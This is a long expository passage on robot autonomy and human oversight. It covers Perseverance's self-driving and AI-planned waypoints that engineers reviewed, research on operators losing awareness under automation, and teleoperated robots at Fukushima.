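People also misjudge the ground. Planners expected a slope called Summerland Trail to be easy because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground both rovers had crossed before, but it was so loose that many drives stopped early. They noticed rocks showing through on the northern side, guessed that it might be less slippery there, and got the rover across by driving it sideways along the slope and backwards. At a place called Midtoya, the rover slipped by more than 94 per cent on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the scientists decided to go elsewhere.

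People also decide when Perseverance may use new software features. The rover began using an updated version of its driving software in August 2025, before the team had finished testing it. Testing was incomplete because the test rover on Earth had been missing some of its wheel motors, which engineers had removed for an endurance test. The team tested the changes it could not switch off and disabled the other new features for months, until it could test them too.

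Perseverance can drive itself, but it still needs a large team. Its robotic operations team, which also looks after the arm and the sampling equipment, has numbered up to 60 engineers. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left during the period they cover, and that budget cuts allowed the team to replace only 40 per cent of them. The staff shortages delayed the rover's autonomy, and the team was still testing the new features when the paper was written.

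### Driving over featureless ground

In late November 2024 Perseverance reached ground with so few features that visual odometry had almost nothing to track. The method worked 99.83 per cent of the time over the whole mission, but here it failed 34 times within 75 metres, 42 per cent of all its failures up to December 2025. The first two drives across this ground stopped early.

Stopping is normally sensible, because a rover that cannot measure its slip may be digging itself in. But waiting would not have helped here, since the ground would have had just as few visible features the next day. For the drive of 3 December, planners switched off the usual protection and let the rover continue as long as visual odometry succeeded at least once every 20 metres. The failures continued for the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more visible features and visual odometry worked normally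 again.

The planners took the figure of 20 metres from the rover's mechanical specifications, according to which it can still free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance without moving. They also knew from previous drives that the ground was firm, so the wheels were unlikely to sink.

This is the same comparison of signal delay with time until harm, except that the time is measured as a distance. At about 90 metres an hour, the rover covers 20 metres in roughly 13 minutes. A signal to Mars and back can take longer than that, so people could not reliably have watched for slip themselves and had to set the limit in advance.

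The planners gave the rover more authority when it had become worse at measuring its own movement. The German white paper on competence would generally advise giving it less. Their decision was reasonable because they knew how much undetected slip the rover could survive. An operator who knew only the drive mode and the fault message would have had no good reason to choose 20 metres over 5 or 50.

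The rover has since gained a way to correct its estimated position. On 2 February 2026, after a drive of 159 metres, it compared pictures of its surroundings with an orbital map. The commercial processor it used is fast but poorly protected against radiation, and its memory has become unreliable, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. The first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical results. With its position corrected, the rover can shrink the keep-out zones again, which should eventually allow drives of more than a kilometre in a single plan. People still upload the map in advance and decide how closely the answers must agree.

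### The arm

Perseverance has much less autonomy in using its arm. To study a rock, it grinds away a patch of the surface and then holds two instruments over it, one of them only 2.55 centimetres away. People always look at the patch before the rover positions the instruments, because nobody can predict its exact shape and the rock occasionally breaks. Waiting takes time but adds little danger, since the rock stays where it is.

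JPL has saved some of that time by automating work on Earth. Engineers used to spend hours checking whether a rock was suitable for grinding, and a program called Target Wizard now does most of the checks in seconds. This removed one of the three planning cycles that each rock needed. But planners no longer had close-up pictures from the first cycle, so they knew the position of the drill less precisely.

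The team dealt with this by separating risks to the job from risks to the rover. It accepted 87 per cent confidence in the drill's position where the worst outcome was a wasted attempt, but still required 99.7 per cent where the arm might hit the rock. The team had no trouble with the next six rocks.

The scientists sometimes push for a riskier target. In March 2025 they badly wanted to study a rock called Great Mountain, although it was more uneven than the guidelines allowed. The team accepted the risk, and the drill slipped without producing a usable patch. The rover could have applied the guidelines and rejected the rock, but whether a rock is worth a failed attempt depends on what the scientists hope to learn from it.

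### Waypoints from an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints set by Claude, an Anthropic generative AI model that can analyse pictures as well as text. These were the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

Claude took over studying orbital images of the ground and laying out the waypoints. JPL's engineers gave it data and lessons from years of driving rovers. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and then reviewed and revised its work. It also wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

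All of this happened on Earth, where the drives changed how people and a computer divided the planning. The rover received a list of waypoints, as it would on any other sol, and found its own way between them, so it gained no new authority.

Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted position along the route. They also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes. At one point the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the rover's own cameras showed the ripples more clearly than those from orbit, but the model's input had not included the rover's pictures. The drivers divided that part of the route into finer steps. Since AutoNav is poor at detecting sand, this was probably one of the places where the rover was least able to correct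 a bad route by itself.

JPL's and Anthropic's accounts do not quite match. JPL says the route was made "without the input of human route planners" and that the model used the same imagery and data as those planners do. Anthropic mentions the changes and the missing camera pictures. Anthropic's account is more convincing, because a company has little reason to invent corrections to its own product.

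People still decided whether the route was good enough, what to change and whether to send it. The model only recommended a route, which is about level 4 on the 1978 scale.

Two successful drives are limited evidence that the model plans as well as a person. AutoNav can steer around a rock between badly placed waypoints, so a mediocre route might also have succeeded. A fairer test would compare routes planned by people and by the model over the same ground, before anyone corrected either. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that using the model would halve the time it takes to plan a route, though the saving depends on how carefully people keep checking its routes.

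NASA does not appear to have announced another such drive since. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described AI route planning as something NASA was testing.

Other researchers want to put more of this ability on the rover itself. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes tests on Earth of a rover with the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance. A machine-learning model recognised hazards by their appearance and added them to the map the navigation software uses to choose a path. If this worked for sand, planners might need to draw fewer keep-out zones. But the model had to run on a separate computer with a graphics processor, because even the test rover's small modern PC was not powerful enough.

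### Seeing why the rover chose a path

Planners can study the rover's choices with Caspian, a tool that turns the data from a drive into an animation. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the drive of 10 December. The ground appears as a white height map, which the rover built as it drove. Black lines in front of the rover show the paths it is evaluating at each moment, pale blue lines mark its wheel tracks, and a pale blue circle marks a waypoint.

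If the rover makes an unexpected detour, a planner can look at the paths it rejected to see why. Without them, the planner would know where the rover went but would have to guess whether the cause was a real rock, an error in the rover's map or a limit that was too strict. Each cause would call for a different change to the next plan.

The animation comes too late for anyone to step in during the drive, and it shows the ground only as the rover mapped it. If AutoNav mistook soft sand for safe, level ground, the height map would also look level there, and planners would have to find the sand in the camera pictures.

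## Do operators understand less when the robot does more?

The engineers who plan Perseverance's drives can study its choices the next day because the rover has stopped, but a submersible pilot may have to take over mid-dive, with seconds to work out what the vehicle was doing. People find it hard to notice and correct a failure after only watching a machine for a while. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The "loop" is the cycle of looking, deciding, acting and seeing the result, and operators leave it when the robot does the deciding and acting.

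If operators generally understand less when the robot does more, as many researchers believe, then more autonomy makes a mission run better until something fails, and then makes the failure worse. Experiments with students mostly support this, but those with trained crews mostly don't, and researchers have argued for years about which to believe.

### Why watching is harder than steering

One proposed cause is fading vigilance. If a submersible follows a pipe by itself for six hours, almost nothing on the screen needs a response, and the pilot's attention drifts. Another is complacency, where the pilot may be wide awake but has stopped checking the vehicle's work because the vehicle has made no mistakes all week.

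A third cause is passive processing, which can affect even an alert pilot who checks everything. To steer through a current, a pilot has to guess its strength, predict where the vehicle will drift, and revise the guess when it drifts further than expected. A pilot who only watches sees the same drift but has made no prediction to compare it with. Similarly, in memory tests, people remember words they came up with themselves better than words they only read.

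Autonomy can also remove information. If the software corrects for the current, the picture stays steady and the pilot can't see how hard the thrusters are working. A failing thruster may go unnoticed until the software can no longer compensate for it. Pilots who rarely steer also lose some skill, so they may understand a failure and still handle it badly.

The best remedy depends on which cause is strongest. Shorter shifts help with fading vigilance, and practice with failures may help with complacency. If passive processing is the main cause, the operator probably has to keep making some decisions.

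In 1995, Endsley and Kiris used a navigation task to study why operators lose awareness when automation does more. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules, either helped participants choose or chose for them, leaving them with varying amounts of control. When the system failed, low awareness was associated with slow decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing. The participants had no second task to distract them, which fits that conclusion, although people's attention can also drift when they have only one thing to watch.

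### Stopping the task to ask questions

In Endsley's method for measuring awareness, researchers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator about the situation at that moment. They then check each answer against the simulator's record. To cover all three parts of situation awareness, they might ask a submersible pilot how far the vehicle is from the seabed, why the picture has turned cloudy, and whether the pipe will still be in view a minute later.

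With this method, researchers don't have to infer a loss of awareness from a mistake, but it relies on memory. A pilot who can't recall the depth may know exactly where to find it on the screen. Some researchers would count that as awareness too, and they prefer to leave the displays on and ask questions while the task continues. Nobody can freeze a real dive, and crews in realistic simulators often dislike the interruption, so researchers who work with professionals tend to use other measures, including one that is the subject of much of the later dispute.

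### The plutonium experiment and two others

In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley published an experiment with a simulated robot that handled containers of plutonium. It is one of the few laboratory studies of the problem to use a robot meant for places too dangerous for people. Ten participants worked with the robot at five levels of automation. The researchers paused the simulation to ask the participants questions, and staged failures that forced them to do the job themselves.

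A meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others, later scored this experiment and 17 more on a common scale. It came out in 2014, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defended it against critics in 2020. It used Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. For each pair of levels in an experiment, the researchers noted whether the more automated one had a significantly higher score, a significantly lower one, or neither. Then

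τ = (H − L) / √(N × (N − T)),

where H is the number of pairs in which the more automated level scored higher, L the number in which it scored lower, T the number with no significant difference, and N the number of all pairs. A value of +1 means that the measure rose at every step up in automation, and −1 that it fell at every step.

The table compares the plutonium experiment with the 1995 navigation task and with *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999). A negative value for workload is good for the operator.

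| Experiment | Routine performance | Recovery after failure | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation task, 1995 | (not scored) | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Control task, 1999 | +0.64 | +0.03 | +0.80 | +0.60 |
| Plutonium robot, 2000 | +0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |

When the plutonium robot was more automated, routine work was somewhat better and operators' workload was much lower, but their awareness was lower and recovery was worse. This pattern is the out-of-the-loop problem that theory predicts.

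A single drop in awareness could produce the table's score of −0.63, so the scores do not show that awareness fell steadily from level to level. Five levels make ten pairs. If awareness was significantly worse at the highest level and the same at the other four, L is 4, T is 6, and tau is −4 / √(10 × 4), or −0.63. A single drop after the lowest level would give the same score. A designer choosing between levels 2 and 3 would need to know where awareness fell.

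In the 1999 experiment, thirty participants worked on a control task that the researchers had divided into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Participants had higher awareness and a lower workload when the computer selected the option, but they recovered less well from failures when the computer had been carrying the options out. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did it alone.

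These findings are hard to see in the table, where the 1999 experiment has a recovery score near zero and a workload that rises with automation. A single ordering from "less" to "more" automated mixes levels where the computer selects with levels where it acts, and their effects partly cancel out. A single level is a poor description of a robot for the same reason.

The three results are less contradictory if choosing and steering use up attention as well as directing it. Autonomy then frees some attention but doesn't determine where it goes. A pilot who no longer has to pick a route can spend the time looking at the seabed and perhaps learn more about it, or can sit back and learn less.

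Research on driving supports this explanation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review, found that automation can improve drivers' awareness compared with manual driving if they are motivated or instructed to look for objects around them, but reduces it if they turn to something else. A highly automated car gives them more opportunity to do so than cruise control, which still requires them to watch the road. Robot operators often turn to another robot. A common argument for autonomy is that it lets one operator run several robots, but this uses the freed attention in the way most likely to reduce the operator's awareness of each one.

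### Eighteen experiments together

Wickens and colleagues call the trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. In their meta-analysis, they counted automation as higher if the computer did more within one of the four stages, from acquiring information to acting, or if it took over later stages. In the table of results, "better" means better for the mission or the operator.

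| Measure | Experiments | Better with more automation | No clear change | Worse | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Recovery after failure | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Workload (negative is better) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | −0.24 |
| Awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |

More autonomy clearly helps in routine work. Its drawbacks are less clear, because operators' awareness fell in fewer than half of the experiments that measured it, and the average drop is only just statistically significant.

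The averages also show how consistent the effects are rather than how large. Most of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used only the order of the levels. An experiment in which automation delayed recovery by two seconds could score the same as one in which the delay was two minutes. A designer who has to fit a human response into a time limit can't use these results to estimate how long the response will take.

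Another problem is that the meta-analysis counted certain errors as signs of lost awareness, such as following wrong advice without noticing that it was wrong. These errors are themselves poor performance, so part of the evidence that lost awareness goes with poor performance is circular. Critics of the concept of awareness object to this kind of reasoning.

The most useful finding for designers is that the harm to recovery rises when automation moves, along the four stages, from helping people understand the situation to helping them choose the action. In six experiments where automation made this move, the benefit in routine work was larger than average, at +0.68, and the harm to recovery was much larger, at −0.90. Wickens and colleagues' explanation is that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation in a way that prepares them to take over.

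For the submersible looking for a leak, the pilot's understanding is at risk when the software goes from marking possible leaks on the video to recommending which valve to inspect first. The pilot still makes the choice, but a pilot who usually agrees with the software has stopped comparing the valves.

The evidence for this line is weaker than the figure of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured recovery after a complete breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. In the 1999 experiment, awareness was higher, not lower, when the computer selected the option. It makes sense to treat the line as a reason to test the robot carefully on both sides of it.

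The meta-analysis also found no safe middle level. Researchers had often recommended a medium level of automation as the best compromise, partly because of the 1995 experiment, but the pooled results suggest that each step up brings some benefit and some risk. Whether the step is worthwhile then depends on how often the automation fails. If a higher level saves G minutes on a normal dive and costs an extra L minutes on a dive where it fails, it saves time on average as long as the probability of failure is below

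G / (G + L).

With invented values of 10 minutes saved and 200 minutes lost, the limit is 10 / 210, or one dive in 21. If a failure means losing the vehicle, the limit is far lower.

One of the 18 experiments, unpublished at the time, was by Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok. They appear to have published it later as *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, in which people controlled a simulated space robot arm. Its scores were the most extreme of the 18. With each step up in automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but awareness fell too. Wickens (2021) still used the arm as one of two main examples in a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*.

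### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and a fifteenth used Air Force staff who were new to the task. Trained crews might do better because they know the system well enough to quickly work out what it is doing, or worse if years of working with a reliable system have made them complacent.

Jamieson and Skraaning tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulation of a power plant (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The crews used computer-based procedures at four degrees of automation, from doing the steps by hand to having the computer do much of the work. In the first half hour, the crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could solve the problem by closing a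 block valve on the same line.

The fault became more dangerous when a disturbance elsewhere in the plant brought the relief system into use. Crews then had to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant. Later, the reactor shut down automatically and the stuck valve caused the same trouble again. Even then, some crews never found the solution.

The crews handled the failure about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not change significantly. Their awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

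This was not an isolated result. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, put it beside five other experiments in realistic settings:

| Participants | Routine performance | Recovery after failure | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff routing uncrewed aircraft | Worse | – | – | No change |
| Military staff supervising several uncrewed aircraft | No change | – | – | No change |
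| Air traffic controllers | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Airline pilots | Better | – | – | – |
| Nuclear plant staff, earlier procedure experiment | Better | No change | No change | No change |
| Licensed nuclear crews, the stuck valve | – | No change | No change | Better |

Higher automation did not worsen recovery in any of the three experiments that measured recovery, or reduce awareness in any of the five that measured awareness. These results seriously challenge a rule meant to apply everywhere.

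The table still makes the case look stronger than it is. The airline pilots have no score for recovery because the automation never broke down completely, but the 2014 meta-analysis cites that experiment as an example of the trade-off, with better performance in routine conditions and worse performance when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning also list the participants in the earlier nuclear experiment as licensed operators, but describe them on another slide as mostly engineers. Judging by the statistics, there were only about six participants. They worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

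Two further studies were more exploratory. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers used test scores, video, interviews and a button pressed by an expert observer to look for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening. They found 17 probable instances among 144 cases, but closer analysis did not show the drop in performance they had expected.

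In the other, they tried to calculate how automated each of six realistic scenarios was by counting what the plant's automatic devices did and for how long. Different formulas could produce almost any ranking of the scenarios. In a laboratory, researchers can change the level of automation without changing the task, but in a real plant the two change together.

In a separate reply to David Kaber, who had defended levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just degree. If so, even a perfect laboratory experiment would not predict what happens in a control room. That claim goes further than their data, which show that the predictions failed in several complex settings, not that they must fail in all of them.

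### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the stuck-valve experiment. The most important is that the lumberjack effect concerns automation that breaks down or gives bad advice, whereas in this experiment a valve failed and the computer-based procedures worked as designed. Automated help with a fault may well improve how people handle it, so Wickens and colleagues would not expect more automation to do harm in this case.

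This objection seems right, but it narrows their own claim. Robots often get into trouble while their software is working as designed. Autosub2 drove its nose into the mud because its altimeter was faulty, and Perseverance can drive into sand because its software does not recognise it. Operators have to deal with these failures too. The stuck valve suggests that high autonomy need not make a trained crew less able to handle them.

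They also objected to how the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reasonably wanted to avoid interrupting the crews, but their measure probably reflects knowledge of the plant as well as awareness of its current state. The rise in awareness is therefore the weakest part of their case. Jamieson and Skraaning reply in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that the meta-analysis also used a loose standard for what counted as a sign of awareness, which is true.

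The operators' opinions fit the trade-off better. At higher degrees of automation, they reported more of the difficulties that researchers associate with being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lumberjack effect is not a prediction about how operators feel, and that the crews may simply have disliked unfamiliar software. But experienced operators can often tell that they are close to losing control before it shows in their results. A mission designer would be unwise to ignore such complaints just because the crew had coped so far.

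The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both sides of a trade-off. It had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a real difference, so Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They calculated that the larger data set had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, but they found none in response time or task performance. This is good evidence against effects of that size, though smaller ones could have gone undetected.

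No new experiment has settled the dispute. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) were still investigating whether automated procedures in nuclear plants reduce operators' workload but also reduce their awareness and make their trust less well placed. Research on cars is also unsettled. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, because earlier studies disagreed about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload or how often they look away from the road.

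### Ten students and a trained crew

An experiment with ten participants can detect a large effect but can easily miss a moderate one. Suppose researchers count how many participants did worse at the higher level of automation. By the usual standard, at least nine of the ten must do worse before the result counts as more than chance. If the higher level makes three people in four do worse, the experiment will reach that standard only about 24 per cent of the time. With eight crews, all eight must do worse, which would happen about 10 per cent of the time. Researchers normally use more sensitive tests that consider how much worse each person did, but those tests are also less likely to detect an effect in a small sample.

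Small samples therefore weaken the evidence on both sides. The plutonium experiment found significant differences, so its size is not a reason to dismiss them, but small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. In the studies of professional crews, "no change" often means only that the researchers could not detect one.

Students have less experience than mission crews. They also learn the task in a few hours, may never have done it by hand for long, and lose nothing if the simulated robot drops its container. These differences matter enough that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used its own test facility to examine whether novices can stand in for experts, the subject of *Novices as models of expert operators*. Student experiments are probably most informative about basic limits, such as how quickly attention fades, and least informative about recovery, which depends heavily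 on knowing the system.

How experiments stage failures may matter even more. To take over from a robot, an operator must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act. If the researchers announce the failure, the experiment measures only the last two steps. Fading vigilance and complacency mostly impair the first, so such experiments probably understate the danger. Their results apply best to robots that reliably report their own faults.

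Staging several unannounced failures in one session has a related weakness. People often miss an automated system's first failure and catch more of the later ones because they have started looking for them. A submersible pilot may see one serious failure in a hundred dives, so how operators respond to the first failure matters most. Each participant can experience only one first failure, so studying it takes many participants, which is why researchers so often stage several failures per session.

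In most laboratory experiments, failures also occur at random, so participants cannot learn when to expect them. Real operators can learn where a robot is weak and save their attention for those places, which few of the students could do. Perseverance's planners, for example, know that the rover is poor at detecting sand, and they look for sand before each drive.

The trade-off should also matter much less when operators have plenty of time. Nearly all these experiments required people to respond within seconds or minutes. A team with a rover stuck on Mars can spend a day studying the pictures, and can usually reconstruct whatever it missed during the drive. But in the earlier example, the pilot of a lunar rover heading for a drop had only about 47 seconds, after allowing for the signal delay, to notice the danger and order a stop. A pilot who had been steering might need five seconds. If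 one who had been looking after three other rovers needed a minute, the rover would have to stop by itself.

No published experiment can supply that number for a particular crew and robot, but a team can measure it. The team could have each operator supervise a long simulated mission at the planned level of autonomy, stage one failure without warning, and time the response. It could then repeat the test with different operators at the next level down. The slowest responses matter more than the average because the robot has to survive those too.

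## What have operators understood during disaster work?

Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem mostly concern operators who do too little. In disaster work, operators have usually done nearly everything, steering the robot by remote control from one moment to the next. Even so, many struggled to work out where the robot was and what was around it, because steering through a narrow camera view takes up attention they need for understanding the scene.

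### Searching rubble through a camera

The clearest field evidence comes from a 16-hour exercise for rescue crews in Miami, on the rubble of a partly collapsed two-storey warehouse. The crews had 20 minutes of instruction on rescue robots beforehand, and not everyone got to drive one. In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) analysed what five operators said to their team-mates while searching the rubble by remote control. Recordings from the robots' cameras showed when the robots were moving.

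The robots moved for 51 per cent of the time. About half of what the operators said concerned the first two parts of situation awareness, perceiving what was there and understanding what it meant. In 16 per cent of their statements, they described the state of the surroundings or connected the picture with something they already knew. That is a small share for a search, since the purpose of a search is to learn about the surroundings.

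The operators were not necessarily trying to work out where the robot was whenever it stood still. Burke and her colleagues had not yet compared the operators' statements with the robots' movements, and a robot may also stand still while its operator looks closely at a possible survivor. Holly Yanco and Jill Drury measured the problem more directly in another search-and-rescue task in 2004. Their operators spent an average of 30 per cent of their time solely on gaining or regaining awareness of the situation, even though their time was limited.

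The operators in Miami made up for what they could not see by asking their team-mates. Those with better awareness talked more about how to search and gave more instructions. Talking may have improved their awareness, but an operator who knows where the robot is also has more to say about where it should go next. Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a job for a team. Other field studies of rescue robots suggest that one robot needs two people, one to work out how to get it down a hole without tangling its safety rope and the other to judge whether a grey shape on the screen is a person.

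The operators had little time to get used to the camera view. Runs in Miami averaged less than 15 minutes, and runs in the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001 averaged only six or seven. The operators in New York were also short of sleep, and dust and poor light hid much of the scene from the camera. They made mistakes as a result, according to *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021).

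None of these studies compared a steered robot with a more autonomous one. They show that an operator can control every movement and still be lost, but they do not separate the effect of steering from the effect of the camera. A robot that found its own way through the rubble would free its operator's hands and some attention, but it would send back the same narrow picture. The operator might even find it harder to tell where the robot was, because they would have no memory of steering its turns.

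Rescue specialists have long wanted robots that are partly autonomous. In *National Science Foundation Summer Field Institute for Rescue Robots*, Murphy (2004) reports that participants ranked perception and situation awareness as the most pressing problems after a 27-hour exercise. They recommended software that works with a person to recognise things, because computer vision could not cope with dense rubble by itself. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, but the idea still makes sense. In Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*, Robin Murphy compares this shared control to riding a horse, where the rider gives a direction and trusts the horse to place its feet.

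### Driving robots into the Fukushima reactors

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency had developed robots for nuclear emergencies after an accident in 1999. When the tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, the robots were still in their containers. Nobody had maintained them, and there were no trained operators. The American company iRobot donated two PackBots, small tracked robots known for bomb disposal, and two larger robots called Warriors. Its engineers trained Japanese workers to drive them.

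According to Chiou and colleagues, these workers had only brief training and then drove the robots for many hours in protective suits. The robots had some autonomous abilities, but the people in charge did not trust those abilities and relied entirely on teleoperation.

One of the lead operators, who used the initials S.H., blogged about the work, and IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* includes translations of posts from April to July 2011. The posts suggest that the operators started with "brief training". Between missions, however, they practised opening doors and climbing stairs, sometimes in the less damaged building of reactor 5. S.H. soon thought that very few people in the world could drive such robots as well.

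Some difficulties remained even with practice. The camera had a very limited field of view, and the screen could show only two of a PackBot's four or five cameras at once. S.H. had to switch his video-game controller between driving and moving the arm, even halfway up a staircase, where he needed the arm to keep the robot from tipping over. Operators wore up to five pairs of gloves and looked at the screen through a bulky mask. The robot's compass display became unreliable indoors.

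*Deployment of Robotics to stabilize the accident at Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (Arahata, 2016) lists the game controller among the good points, as "easy to operate". Arahata worked for TEPCO, which owns the plant. Both opinions may be right, since a controller can be easy to learn in a car park but awkward to use on a broken staircase.

S.H. also found it "immensely helpful" to have a small 3D image on the screen showing how far the robot was leaning. The image did not make the robot any more autonomous, but it saved the operator from having to work out the lean from a tilted picture.

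The operators' knowledge of the building also helped. They had worked there and knew roughly where each pipe and cable ran, whereas staff from TEPCO's headquarters could become disoriented. On some missions S.H. navigated while a colleague drove, much as the rescue studies recommend. An outside crew that drove better might well have understood less of what it saw.

A second robot could also provide a view the first lacked. In September 2011 the Japan Atomic Energy Agency sent a rebuilt robot into reactor building 2 to look for sources of gamma radiation. The robot carried an instrument for finding them but no camera for driving. The team had planned to watch it through a camera on a tripod, but used a PackBot instead.

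The operators did all this close to the reactors, because the plant had no communications system that would let them work from further away. On one mission in June 2011, they sat in a shielded truck with a cable running to the first of two PackBots, which relayed their signals to the second by radio. A man from their company's headquarters moved the traffic cones protecting the cable and drove over it several times. The link cut out two or three times, but the cable survived. S.H. wrote that they would have lost both robots if the cable had broken.

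### The loss of Quince

Quince, a tracked rescue robot built by Japanese universities and a research institute, arrived at the plant in June 2011. Radio was unreliable inside the reactor buildings, so its engineers had given it a communications cable. They had also added cameras and simplified its controls because they expected novices to drive it.

On 20 October, during its sixth mission, Quince climbed to the top floor of reactor building 2. On the way back its cable snagged and failed, stranding it on the third floor. According to Modern Power Systems, the robot had measured 40 millisieverts an hour there. At that rate, a worker sent to fetch it would reach Japan's normal annual limit of 50 millisieverts in an hour and a quarter.

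Quince was in a safe state in that standing still did not put it in greater danger. But waiting could not restore the link, so the robot was as unreachable as the Autosub2 submersible under its ice shelf. Permission to drive back on its own might have saved it, but only if it could also descend a staircase and free itself from the snagged cable without an operator, which would be difficult for a robot built for teleoperation.

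The engineers chose simpler changes for the first robot's successors. Nuclear Engineering International describes an automatic cable winder and a radio in addition to the cable. The operator's screen shows seven camera views, including one of the winder, and how much cable is out. A single button collects the readings from all the sensors at once. Arahata lists the automatic winding and the backup radio as lessons from using the first robot on site.

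The new winder took over a job that needs constant attention but little judgement, and the extra camera let the operator check that it was working. Modern Power Systems' *Fukushima unit 2 undergoes survey by robot* reports that the new robot, Quince 2, reached the fifth floor of the same building and surveyed the radiation there. One successful climb does not prove that the robot succeeded because of the winder, but the engineers had at least dealt with the fault that stranded the previous robot.

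The loss was unusual. Kawatsuma reports in *Nuclearized Robotics* that more than 20 robots took part in the emergency response and only two failed to return, neither because of radiation. The electronics withstood the radiation better than many people had feared, and communication was the greater problem.

### Fukushima in 2025 and 2026

People still control the main robots at Fukushima by hand, but now from a proper control room and with far more preparation. In June 2026 TEPCO began removing spent fuel from the storage pool of reactor 2 with three remote-controlled cranes. The workers had practised repeatedly with dummy fuel of almost the same shape and weight, and by November they said the job was going smoothly (*Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly*, 2026).

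Getting melted fuel out of the reactors is much harder. The reactors contain about 880 tons of debris (Ida, 2026, *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*), and TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams by October 2026. That month it began sending a robotic arm into reactor 2 for an investigation that should take about half a year. The arm will cut away rails and cables with water jets and collect pictures and 3D data. TEPCO expects to use it to remove a few more grams in 2027 (Jiji Press, 2026, *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*).

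The arm is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tons and has 18 axes of movement, according to IRID (2026), the Japanese institute that helped develop it. It reached Japan in July 2021, so it went through more than five years of tests and changes before it entered the reactor. TEPCO (2025) describes tests in which operators in a simulated control room watched camera pictures beside a virtual-reality view. For the real job, TEPCO (2026) planned for its own operators to control the arm from a remote operations centre.

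The virtual view deals with the same problem S.H. had with his camera. A picture from the tip of a 22-metre arm does not show whether the middle of the arm is about to touch a pipe. According to TEPCO (2026), the operators therefore also use a computer model of the arm and its surroundings to judge how far apart they are. This lets them view the arm from outside without a second robot.

But the model can show only what somebody has already measured. If a cable has come loose since the last scan, the model may show a clear path where the cable now hangs, and the operators have to notice the cable in the camera picture. Collecting new 3D data is one of the arm's first jobs, so the operators' understanding should improve as the work goes on.

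Low autonomy suits this job better than it suited the emergency in 2011. The debris is not moving, so the operators can usually stop the arm and discuss what they see. They can also rehearse each movement. Their main weakness is still the equipment between them and the robot. TEPCO (2026) reports that water in a connector caused a communications fault during tests. TEPCO also had to investigate faulty cameras during an earlier attempt to retrieve debris (Fukushima Nuclear Accident Archive's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station status of the investigation into camera malfunctions*).

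Other parts of the plant need different robots. The only usable way into reactor 3's containment vessel is a pipe about 14 centimetres wide, so TEPCO chose very small drones to look inside (TEPCO, *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area)*, 2026).

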